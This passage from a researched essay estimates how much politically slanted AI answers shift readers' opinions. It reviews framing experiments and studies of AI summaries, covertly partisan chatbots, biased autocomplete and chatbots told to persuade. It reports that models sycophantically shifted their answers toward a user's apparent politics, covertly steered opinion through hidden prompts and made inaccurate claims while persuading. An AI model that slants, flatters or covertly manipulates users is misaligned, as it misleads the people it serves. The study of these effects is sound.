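Replications avoid much of this problem, because a team that publicly announces a replication will normally report the result whatever it is. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that Many Labs 2, a project that repeated published psychology experiments with new participants, confirmed that framing people as "consumers" lowered trust that others would conserve water. This is good evidence that a small change of wording can have a real effect, but trust in other people during a water shortage differs from opinion on a disputed policy.

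A replication of the Klan rally experiment raises the possibility that framing studies understate the effect on people who read the text. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes how Berinsky and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with several questions to detect inattentive participants. Framing can't influence people who skip the text, so if a fifth of participants did so and the measured effect was 0.20, the effect on the others would be 0.25. People who ask an AI assistant a question presumably want the answer, so they may read it more carefully than a paid survey participant reads an article.

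*Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects* (Hopkins and Mummolo, 2017), a larger study of familiar issues, tested how far a frame's influence extends. In December 2011, 3,318 American adults received arguments about terrorism, crime, health care or economic stimulus, each attributed to an unnamed senator, and then answered questions about federal spending on all four issues and on poverty. Each argument had its largest effect on its own issue or the most similar one, and only the arguments about crime and health care had a detectable effect beyond their own issue. This suggests that a slanted answer about rent caps might shift opinion on other housing policies a little, but is unlikely to turn the reader into a supporter of the left or right in general. A model that leans the same way on many issues would have to shift opinion on each one more or less separately.

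### Emphasis or new information

Even an unbiased average of framing experiments might be the wrong figure for subtle slant, because many of the frames in those experiments also give people new facts. Hopkins and Mummolo set out a simple model that separates the two influences. A person's attitude is the sum of all the considerations the person has in mind, each multiplied by its weight. With two considerations, the formula is:

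attitude = (value of consideration 1 × its weight) + (value of consideration 2 × its weight)

Suppose a reader values a rent cap's benefit to sitting tenants at +3 and the loss of flats at −2. If each has a weight of 0.5, the reader's attitude to the cap is 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5. An answer that stresses the tenants but tells the reader nothing new might shift the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, which raises the attitude to 1.8 − 0.8 = +1.0.

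A reader who has never heard that landlords might withdraw flats considers only the benefit to tenants, so that benefit gets full weight and the attitude is +3. If an answer mentions the lost flats and the reader weights both points equally, the attitude drops to +0.5. This fall of 2.5 is five times the shift from emphasis in the first case. The numbers are invented, but they show why adding or withholding a consideration can shift an attitude much more than stressing one the reader already has.

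The political scientists Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argued in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. Hopkins and Mummolo cite them among several critics who warn that the usual designs can't separate framing from information or open persuasion. Berk's wealth tax frames have this problem because they gave participants different information. Participants who saw the favourable frame read that the richest 10% of Germans own about 67% of the country's wealth and the poorest half about 1%. Those who saw the unfavourable one read a warning that the wealthy would move their capital abroad, reducing investment and threatening jobs. Hopkins and Mummolo tried to avoid this problem by writing arguments that Americans would already know, but their text on terrorism ended with a call for more searches of suspicious passengers, which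 is open advocacy rather than a lopsided summary.

If Leeper and Slothuus are right, an AI answer that gives both sides' facts and merely puts one side first should have less effect than the average frame in these experiments. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, found in 20 survey experiments that new information changed people's minds on political issues only by small amounts. If information influences people more than emphasis does and still moves them only a little, emphasis alone should move them very little. This reasoning doesn't apply to an answer that omits one side's main point.

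One of Amsalem and Zoizner's results seems to count against this argument. They found no difference in size between the effects of equivalency frames and emphasis frames. Equivalent wordings add no facts, so if framing effects came mostly from information, emphasis frames should have had larger effects. But experiments with equivalency frames are uncommon. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, cite an earlier review in which only 10% of 372 political framing experiments used them. When they tried to sort those 38 experiments, they counted 9 about risky choices like the disease problem, 11 that compared persuasive messages which weren't always logically equivalent, and only 5 that described the same fact in positive or negative terms. If Amsalem and Zoizner's collection has a similar mix, the equal averages are weak evidence that a plain change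 of wording is as powerful as a one-sided set of facts.

Both influences probably operate, in proportions that vary by reader. Slothuus, in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, found experimentally that frames changed opinions through different psychological processes depending on who received them. In terms of the model, a slanted answer might give one reader a new consideration and lead another to give more weight to an old one. It is not yet known how much of the 0.41 would remain in an experiment that kept the facts identical and changed only the emphasis.

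### Equivalent wordings on real problems

Sahn and colleagues came closer than most framing researchers to separating the effect of wording from the effect of information. They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,510 American adults in January 2020. Half of the participants read a single statistic about a social problem. For example, some read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate care in an emergency, and others read that 20% live too far away. The other problems were students leaving high school without a diploma, unsafe drinking water, and plastic and other debris in fish. Participants then rated their reactions on seven-point scales.

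The negative wording increased concern on every measure. Anger rose by 0.67 scale points (d = 0.36), worry by d = 0.26 and the perceived seriousness of the problem by d = 0.28. The priority that people wanted the government to give the problem rose less, by d = 0.16, and the contaminated fish problem accounted for much of that. On the other three problems, the effect on priority ranged from 0.03 to 0.14 and was not statistically significant.

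The other half of the participants read about a policy as well as a problem. In the hospital version, a programme costing $10 billion a year was described either as raising the share of Americans living close enough to a hospital from 80% to 90% or as cutting the share living too far away from 20% to 10%. The wording had no detectable effect on approval of the policy, willingness to support a petition or willingness to volunteer.

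Sahn and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between problems and policies. Thinking about government may prompt people to deliberate, or it may bring to mind opinions they already hold. The second idea is supported by the finding that people's party was more closely related to their views on government priority than to their anger, worry or sense of how serious the problem was. The policy texts were also long, and the crucial wording came at the end, where participants may have stopped reading closely.

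The null result for policies does not rule out a small effect of wording on support. About 1,700 people took part in that half of the study, and a sample of that size would detect a true difference of d = 0.1 only a little more than half the time. It would almost certainly have detected an effect anywhere near 0.41.

People usually worry that slanted AI answers will change opinions about what governments should do, but in these results the wording had little or no effect on such opinions. The results also suggest caution about experiments that measure alarm, which moves more easily than support for a policy. Sahn and colleagues chose their problems and statistics partly to make an effect visible. They used statistics with an 80–20 split because earlier studies had found larger effects when the two numbers were further apart, and they included contaminated fish because it had produced a large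 effect in a pilot study. But they included hospitals and high schools as a hard test, because the pilot had shown the weakest effects there.

### A starting range

Sahn and colleagues had no control group, so their figures also describe the gap between opposed frames and must be halved to estimate the effect of one slanted text. The table shows the halved figures, converted into percentage points using the bell-curve method for an evenly divided public. For seriousness and priority, the percentage points show only what a shift of the same size would mean for a yes-or-no question.

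| Result | Opposed frames (d) | One frame against a neutral text (d) | Equivalent shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsalem and Zoizner, attitudes | 0.41 | about 0.20 | 8 percentage points |
| Sahn and colleagues, seriousness of a problem | 0.28 | 0.14 | 5.6 percentage points |
| Sahn and colleagues, government priority | 0.16 | 0.08 | 3.2 percentage points |
| Sahn and colleagues, policy support | none detected | none detected | none detected |

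A defensible starting range is d = 0.1 to 0.2, or about 4 to 8 percentage points in an evenly divided public. The upper end is half of Amsalem and Zoizner's average, with no deduction for publication bias. The lower end is close to half of Sahn and colleagues' effect on government priority. The range applies to people's attitudes on an issue just after they have read one clearly slanted text about it.

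A subtle slant could easily have a smaller effect. Many experimental frames present only one side's case, whereas an assistant's answer often mentions both sides and favors one through the order or space it gives them. If the slanted and balanced answers contain the same facts, the slant also adds no new information, and new information may account for much of the average framing effect. The true effect could therefore be zero for an answer whose slant most readers would never notice.

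## Checking the figure against experiments with slanted AI text

The starting range of d = 0.1 to 0.2 comes from experiments with slanted texts written by humans. AI text could have a larger effect, because readers may treat a chatbot as an impartial reference work, or a smaller one, because its slant is usually milder than a campaign message's. Several research teams have now measured the effect of AI text.

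### Summaries of two little-known events

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events that few of them would have known much about. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for six days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups known as the Third World Liberation Front, who wanted universities to teach the history and cultures of students of colour. Their protests led to the first departments of ethnic studies.

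Each participant read both accounts in one of four versions, chosen at random. One version came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers asked the model to answer as a historian and teacher and gave it no political instruction. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, along with a liberal's or a conservative's answers. The default version tests latent slant, and the liberal and conservative versions test prompted slant. All three AI versions used only accurate facts.

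After each account, participants gave their opinions on related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should serve social justice causes. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47. The average was 3.57 after the default AI version (d = 0.14), 3.67 after the liberal one (d = 0.28) and 3.36 after the conservative one (d = −0.13). All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant.

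The default effect of 0.14 would shift an evenly divided public by 5.6 percentage points, near the middle of the starting range. The liberal and conservative versions are about 0.4 apart, very close to the average that Amsalem and Zoizner found for opposed frames. AI-written slant therefore seems to work about as well as the slant in ordinary framing experiments. But the close match is partly luck, because with about 480 people per version, each of these values could easily be off by 0.13 in either direction. The true default effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.27.

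### What else differed from Wikipedia

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, report further results, evidently from the same experiment. People who read the default AI summaries answered more factual questions about the events correctly than people who read Wikipedia (d = 0.48). The AI texts also had shorter sentences and scored as easier to read, so the default summary and the Wikipedia text differed in more than slant. Readers who learn more about why the workers went on strike might become more sympathetic to strikes even if the text isn't slanted.

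The liberal and conservative versions both produced better recall than Wikipedia, yet they moved opinion in opposite directions, so better recall cannot explain the gap of 0.4 between them. It could explain why the liberal version moved opinion twice as far as the conservative one. Suppose that any clear AI account of a strike and a student protest moves readers slightly to the left. A neutral AI summary would then score higher than Wikipedia, and the midpoint between the liberal and conservative versions, about 3.52, would be a better guess at its score. The default version is only about 0.05 points above that midpoint, which gives a d of roughly 0.07.

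This calculation assumes that the two prompted slants were equally strong. Shu and colleagues suggest that they may not have been, because a liberal prompt matches the model's latent bias and a conservative prompt works against it. If the conservative version was weaker, the figure of 0.14 still holds. A reasonable estimate of the effect is between 0.07 and 0.14.

Wikipedia may not have been neutral either. Karell and colleagues don't believe any source can be unbiased, and they chose Wikipedia because it is where people might otherwise have looked. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites research that found Wikipedia generally neutral, but less so in political articles. The experiment understated the slant of the default summaries if the two Wikipedia accounts leaned left, and overstated it if they leaned right. Wikipedia is the right baseline for predicting what happens when people switch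 from an encyclopedia to a chatbot, but it only approximates a balanced answer.

### How far the default result carries

When Shu and colleagues tested liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Either these tests missed a real effect or the effect in the whole sample is partly chance. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 160 people per version, and a test that small would detect a d of 0.14 only about one time in four. However, the researchers' Bayesian analyses, which compare the evidence for no effect with the evidence for one, moderately favoured no effect. The result for the liberal version was firmer, with all three groups moving by about 0.2 scale points.

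The events were obscure, which probably made readers easier to sway, since few had heard the other side of the Seattle strike. But the opinion questions were about strikes and curricula in general, on which many people already have views, so the result also covers subjects people have thought about. Participants answered straight after reading, so it covers only the first few minutes.

The model is also old, since the fieldwork took place in spring 2024. GPT-4o's default accounts of many similar events leaned the same way, but later models may differ. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six newer models still leaned left by default. But a cue that the user was a conservative Republican moved the models' answers on one set of survey questions 28 to 62 percentage points to the right.

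### One-sided summaries above search results

Search engines now place AI summaries alongside ordinary results, which can themselves shift attitudes when they overrepresent one viewpoint, according to earlier research that *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) reviews. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested what a slanted summary adds. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o wrote only from the headlines and snippets on the page. The researchers had told it to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

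The summaries still shifted attitudes. Compared with people who saw the page without a summary, those who saw the benefit summary rated the product or practice more favourably by d = 0.25, and those who saw the harm summary rated it less favourably by d = 0.27. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The experiment had no balanced AI summary for comparison, but if the mere presence of a summary had moved people in one direction, the two effects would not have been so nearly equal and opposite.

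Participants also said whether they supported restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, and these policy opinions moved less than their attitudes. The harm summary shifted them by d = 0.23 in the direction of its slant. The benefit summary's effect was only 0.04, which could be due to chance. The average is about 0.14, roughly half the effect on attitudes. Sahn and colleagues found a similar pattern with equivalent wordings.

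Xu and colleagues also compared identical summaries at the top and in the middle of the page. A harm summary shifted attitudes by 0.17 more when it came at the top. For benefit summaries the difference was 0.10, which was not significant by itself, and position had no detectable effect on policy support. Because only the position changed, these figures are useful for judging an assistant that gives both sides but puts one first. They may be too high for that case, though. Some people probably never read as far as the middle of the page, so part of the difference may come from people missing the summary there.

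The experiment does not fit the definition of slant perfectly, because some participants saw factually wrong material, which the researchers corrected afterwards. Its topics were also about health rather than party politics. The benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, but the harm summaries shifted attitudes about equally regardless of how much people knew.

It is harder to say how closely these summaries resemble real ones. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared AI and traditional search on 11,000 real queries and found large differences in which sources the systems cited and how selectively they used them. The audit involved no readers, so it cannot show whether anyone noticed these differences or was affected by them. A slanted summary might also change readers' impressions of what the majority thinks, which Xu and colleagues did not measure. *The Wisdom of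 the Loudest* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries of social media discussions can have this effect.

### Conversations with covertly partisan chatbots

Chatbot users can ask follow-up questions or request the other side's case, which might weaken a slant's effect or give it more chances to work. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers didn't mention that it might be biased, and secretly added an instruction to each message telling the model to respond as "a radical left US Democrat", "a radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen.

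The biased versions expressed their slant subtly, but it was much stronger than an ordinary assistant's default slant. Their instructions specified which side to take on each topic and forbade naming a party or ideology. Fisher and colleagues tried several wordings and chose "radical" partly because it hid the bias better than "far right". On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

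In the first task, participants discussed two obscure topics. One was a conservative cause, either covenant marriage (which makes divorce harder) or a foreign policy that disregards allies. The other was a liberal cause, either zoning for multifamily housing or the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking. Participants gave their opinion before and after exchanging at least three messages with the chatbot. Most used it like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was.

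On the conservative causes, Democrats moved in the direction of their chatbot's slant, and the liberal chatbot also moved Republicans to the left. On the liberal causes, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect there compared with the neutral one, apparently because the neutral chatbot had already moved people to the left despite being instructed to be neutral.

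The effect sizes are hard to compare with those of the other studies. Fisher and colleagues report coefficients from a logistic regression, and the significant ones range from 0.79 to 1.44. A standard conversion turns these into about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, but these are standard deviations of the change in people's opinions, not of the opinions themselves. Only about 50 people from each party used each chatbot, so only a large effect could reach significance, and the published figures probably overstate the true ones.

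The second task measures shifts in budget shares, which are a more natural unit. Participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, then revised their budget after consulting the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion of the allocation, so many were taking advice rather than reading a summary.

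Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the arguments in the budget conversations. The three chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, but their framing clearly differed, with the conservative one stressing security and the liberal one fairness. The researchers suggest that this framing influenced people's decisions. They may be right, but the chatbots were also instructed to recommend more money for particular services, and a mayor could follow such a recommendation without being affected by its framing.

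### Suggestions while people write

Writing assistants can even put slant into the user's own text by suggesting words for it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly prompted GPT-3 to argue for one side.

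In a survey after the task, people who had seen positive suggestions were more favourable to social media than the unaided writers by d = 0.22, and people who had seen negative ones were less favourable by d = 0.19. These two groups were about 0.4 apart, as in Shu and colleagues' experiment. But Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong to find out what such a tool could do, and raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side.

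Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments in the journal *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the first in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In it, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. Afterwards, the attitudes of those who received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. If the standard deviation was between 1 and 1.3 points, as is typical of such scales, d would be roughly 0.35 to 0.5. The shift also appeared among the about 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

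The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's side, and people who wrote unaided did not. The shift appeared across all the topics, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The death penalty is a very familiar political issue, so strongly slanted AI text can evidently move opinion on well-known subjects as well as obscure ones.

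These figures are still a poor guide to slanted answers that people only read. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued with a claim that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion presents an argument as the writer's own sentence, and people may infer what they think from what they write. In the standardised testing experiment, another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and the list had less effect than the live suggestions, which supports this idea. Reading a chatbot's answer is much more like reading the list.

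### Whether people notice the slant

Most users of the biased writing assistants thought them fair. Jakesch and colleagues found that only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of people whose views it contradicted. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

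Fisher and colleagues found more suspicion. After talking to a biased chatbot, 54% of participants in each party said that it was probably or definitely biased. The difference may come from the wording of the question. People may agree that suggestions are "reasonable and balanced" mainly because they seem reasonable, while being asked directly about bias can make them suspect it. Guessing would also give a figure near 50%, so 54% is hard to interpret without the share of users of the neutral chatbot who called it biased.

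Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, those who recognised it shifted about as much as those who did not, although this comparison was not randomised and involved few people. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning some participants in advance did not reduce the shift, but *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that warnings did weaken ChatGPT's influence in conversation. The slant in all these studies was strong. People presumably notice the slant of an ordinary default answer less often, but there is also less slant for them to react to.

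### Separating framing from facts and argument

The studies differ so much in design that their effects belong side by side only with the comparisons that produced them.

| Study | Slant | Topic | Comparison group | Effect | Delay before measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, default | Latent, in GPT-4o's summaries | Issues related to a 1919 strike and 1968 student protests | Readers of Wikipedia | d = 0.14 | None |
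| Shu and colleagues, prompted | Liberal or conservative perspective | The same | Readers of Wikipedia | d = 0.28 (liberal), −0.13 (conservative) | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Summary of only benefits or only harms | Four health issues | The same search page without a summary | Attitudes: d = 0.25 and −0.27; policy: 0.04 and 0.23 in the summary's direction | None |
| Fisher and colleagues | Chatbot told to take a radical partisan's side | Four obscure political topics and a city budget | Users of a chatbot told to be neutral | Significant in 5 of 8 topic comparisons; budget shares changed by up to 6.6 points | None |
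| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing suggestions for one side | Social media | Unaided writers | d = 0.22 and −0.19 | Minutes |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing suggestions for one side | Standardised testing and four other issues | Unaided writers | Almost half a point on a five-point scale | Short; no long-term follow-up |

Xu and colleagues came closest to isolating framing, because everyone had the same facts on the page. Their result is evidence against the argument that emphasis does very little unless it brings new information, but it doesn't refute it, since someone who skimmed the twelve results may have learned a fact only from the summary. The comparison between showing the summary at the top and in the middle of the page is stricter, because even the summary was identical.

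Shu and colleagues only partly controlled which facts appeared. All four versions of each account contained the answers to the study's factual questions, but they could otherwise differ in what they included. The experiment therefore measures the effect of slant as a whole, including omission, rather than emphasis alone. Neither Fisher and colleagues nor the writing-assistant researchers isolated framing. Their models produced arguments for one side, so those experiments are more like tests of chatbots told to persuade.

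In the two best-controlled studies, a single, clearly slanted text had an effect on attitudes of about 0.2 (the average of Shu and colleagues' two prompted versions) and 0.26 (Xu and colleagues). Both are at or above the top of the starting range, so these results give no reason to lower that range for strongly slanted AI text. Only Shu and colleagues' default summaries were slanted without anyone asking for it. Their effect was 0.07 to 0.14, which would shift opinion by about 3 to 6 percentage points in an evenly divided public. It was measured within minutes of participants reading about an unfamiliar event.

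## Setting an upper limit from chatbots told to persuade

The figure of 0.07 to 0.14 for default slant comes from one experiment with about 480 people per version. Far more people have taken part in experiments with chatbots told to change their minds. Such a chatbot can stress one side, as a slanted answer does, but it can also present a lot of evidence, answer objections and keep arguing for several turns. Other things being equal, a slanted answer should shift opinions less than such a chatbot does. These experiments therefore give a rough upper limit for the effect of ordinary slant, and an estimate above it would need a special explanation.

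### Arguing for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for one candidate) to 100 (for the other). In the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points. Most Americans had known of Donald Trump for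 years and had probably thought much less about psychedelics, which may explain part of the difference.

Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the chatbot arguing for her than among people who had talked to the one arguing for Trump. The corresponding gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki in Poland. These gaps compare chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so the effect of one such chatbot compared with a neutral conversation would be roughly half as large.

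Berk's German experiment found almost no effect on voting, but its texts were about policies, while these chatbots argued directly for a candidate. An assistant that leans one way on rent caps is more like Berk's texts. The election results set an upper limit on the effect of slanted answers about the candidates themselves.

### Arguing for a policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on policies. Its three experiments in Britain covered 19 models and 707 political positions, and had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 if people who took part more than once are counted once. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. In the third experiment, the effect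 ranged from 8.6 points for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 11.8 points for a March 2025 version.

These two versions differed only in post-training, the tuning a developer gives a model after its initial training on text. By comparison, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4. Of the eight instructions the researchers tried, telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction.

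Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also shifted opinions more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Slant as defined here contains no false statements, so if falsehoods had caused much of the effect, the ceiling for a truthful answer would have to be lower.

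### Turning the results into a ceiling

The most useful result for slanted answers in these experiments comes from people who read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. This is much closer to asking an assistant one question and reading the reply. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by about 3 to 3.6 points more.

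Hackenburg and colleagues call these shifts percentage points, but they are points on an attitude scale, not changes in the share of people who support a policy. Converting them to changes in that share requires the standard deviation of the answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the same kind of scale with 1,500 British adults and reported some results both in points and as Cohen's d. Dividing the first by the second implies a standard deviation of 25 to 27 points. The table assumes 26 and uses the bell-curve method for an evenly divided public.

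| What people read or did | Shift on the 0–100 scale | Approximate d | Rise in support from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 0.23 | 9 percentage points |
| Read a message by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 0.27 | 10 percentage points |
| Talked to GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 8.8 | 0.34 | 13 percentage points |
| Talked to GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 12.6 | 0.48 | 19 percentage points |
| Talked to the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions | 15.9 | 0.61 | 23 percentage points |

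The GPT-5.6 figure is from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and is probably high for a typical issue. They chose 60 issues on which earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade, and they compared opinions before and after the conversation, with no control group that skipped it. The last row is from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that about 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

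A reasonable ceiling for a single answer is therefore about d = 0.25, or 10 percentage points in an evenly divided public. The estimate for GPT-4o's default slant, 0.07 to 0.14, is about a quarter to a little over half of that, which is plausible for text that nobody designed to persuade. More surprisingly, the strongly slanted texts moved readers roughly as far as an outright argument of similar length. Shu and colleagues' liberal and conservative accounts averaged about 0.2, and Xu and colleagues' one-sided summaries about 0.26. The topics, countries and questions all differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think that a one-sided summary is much weaker than advocacy.

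### Compared with campaign advertisements

David Rand, one of the researchers behind the American election experiment, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points is "not a huge effect" but is substantially bigger than video advertisements usually achieve. That comparison relied on earlier advertising experiments with different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots and advertisements directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

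In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30-to-60-second video in favour of lower college tuition fees for illegal immigrants, talk to a chatbot that argued the same case, or watch an unrelated video. The advocacy video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3. A technical fault left the minimum-wage advertisement blank, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier experiment. After an adjustment for differences between the participants, the advertisement's effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, these are real changes in the share of supporters, and they are close to the converted figures for conversations in the table.

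The chatbots had more time than the advertisements to make their case. Half of the conversations ran to seven turns or more, and the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words. The comparison therefore shows that a conversation can persuade more than an advertisement, but not that it persuades more per minute. People can also see an advertisement without choosing to, whereas a chatbot can persuade only those who talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a paid survey would sit through a long, demanding political discussion with an AI. This doubt applies less to slanted answers, because the user has already asked the question and wants to read the reply.

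Newer models have not raised the upper limit much. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four models on people who disagreed with the position the chatbot argued for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted a net 18.7% of them, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. These results are in the same range as those from August, although the two experiments used different participants and the November one also had chatbots arguing the opposite positions. The experiments here do not include models released since the summer of 2026.

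### What remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again one month later. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of its original size. In a second set of conversations, 42% of the effect remained. The effect of the written message had fallen from 6.1 points to 3.0, so the conversation had almost no advantage over the message by then. The true value for the message could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points, but a persuasive text can evidently affect opinions for weeks. By the table's conversion, 3.0 points is about d = 0.12.

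In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained more than a month later. They estimated this from how far each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up. About 16% of participants did not come back, and if all of them had returned to their original views, the share would be about a quarter.

This method detects small lasting effects more easily than a plain comparison of the two groups, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment, since people whose opinions shift a lot during a conversation may differ from those whose opinions don't. The plain comparison gave a similar figure, 26%, but was too imprecise to rule out zero. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, so their experiments cannot show whether newer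 models have longer-lasting effects. The effect of a slant that gives readers no new facts to remember might fade faster than the effect of any of these arguments.

### Would emphasis alone do less?

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, a change of emphasis should shift opinion much less. Suppose an answer about the rent cap leaves out three claims that favour landlords, and leaving out an opposing claim has the same effect as adding a supporting one. At 0.3 points per claim, opinion would move by 0.9 points on the 0–100 scale, or about 1.4 percentage points of support in an evenly divided city. By the same calculation, an answer that kept all the claims and changed only their order would have no effect.

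The number of claims helps to explain why some conditions worked better than others, but it seems to account for only a small part of the average effect. The average conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments contained 5.6 claims and moved opinion by 9.4 points. At 0.3 points each, the claims would account for only 1.7 of those points. The rest must have another source, unless the first few claims matter far more than later ones.

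Other experiments give mixed support to the idea that chatbots persuade mainly through facts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot in Canada to avoid facts and evidence, the rise in intended votes for Poilievre fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. The same instruction made no significant difference to intended votes for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. Chen and colleagues gave their models the instruction that had worked best in Britain and found no overall gain. With GPT-5, it cut the effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it argue worse in general, so a weaker effect does not prove that the facts themselves were persuasive.

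Chen and colleagues then looked for features of the conversations that went with larger changes of opinion. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was most strongly associated with change, while conversations that acknowledged uncertainty and trade-offs changed opinions less. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may start suggesting petitions once someone already seems to agree. But an ordinary assistant's answer about rent caps usually discusses trade-offs and rarely tells anyone to sign anything, so it lacks much of what might make these chatbots persuasive, whether one-sided evidence or calls to act.

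### Would unnoticed slant meet less resistance?

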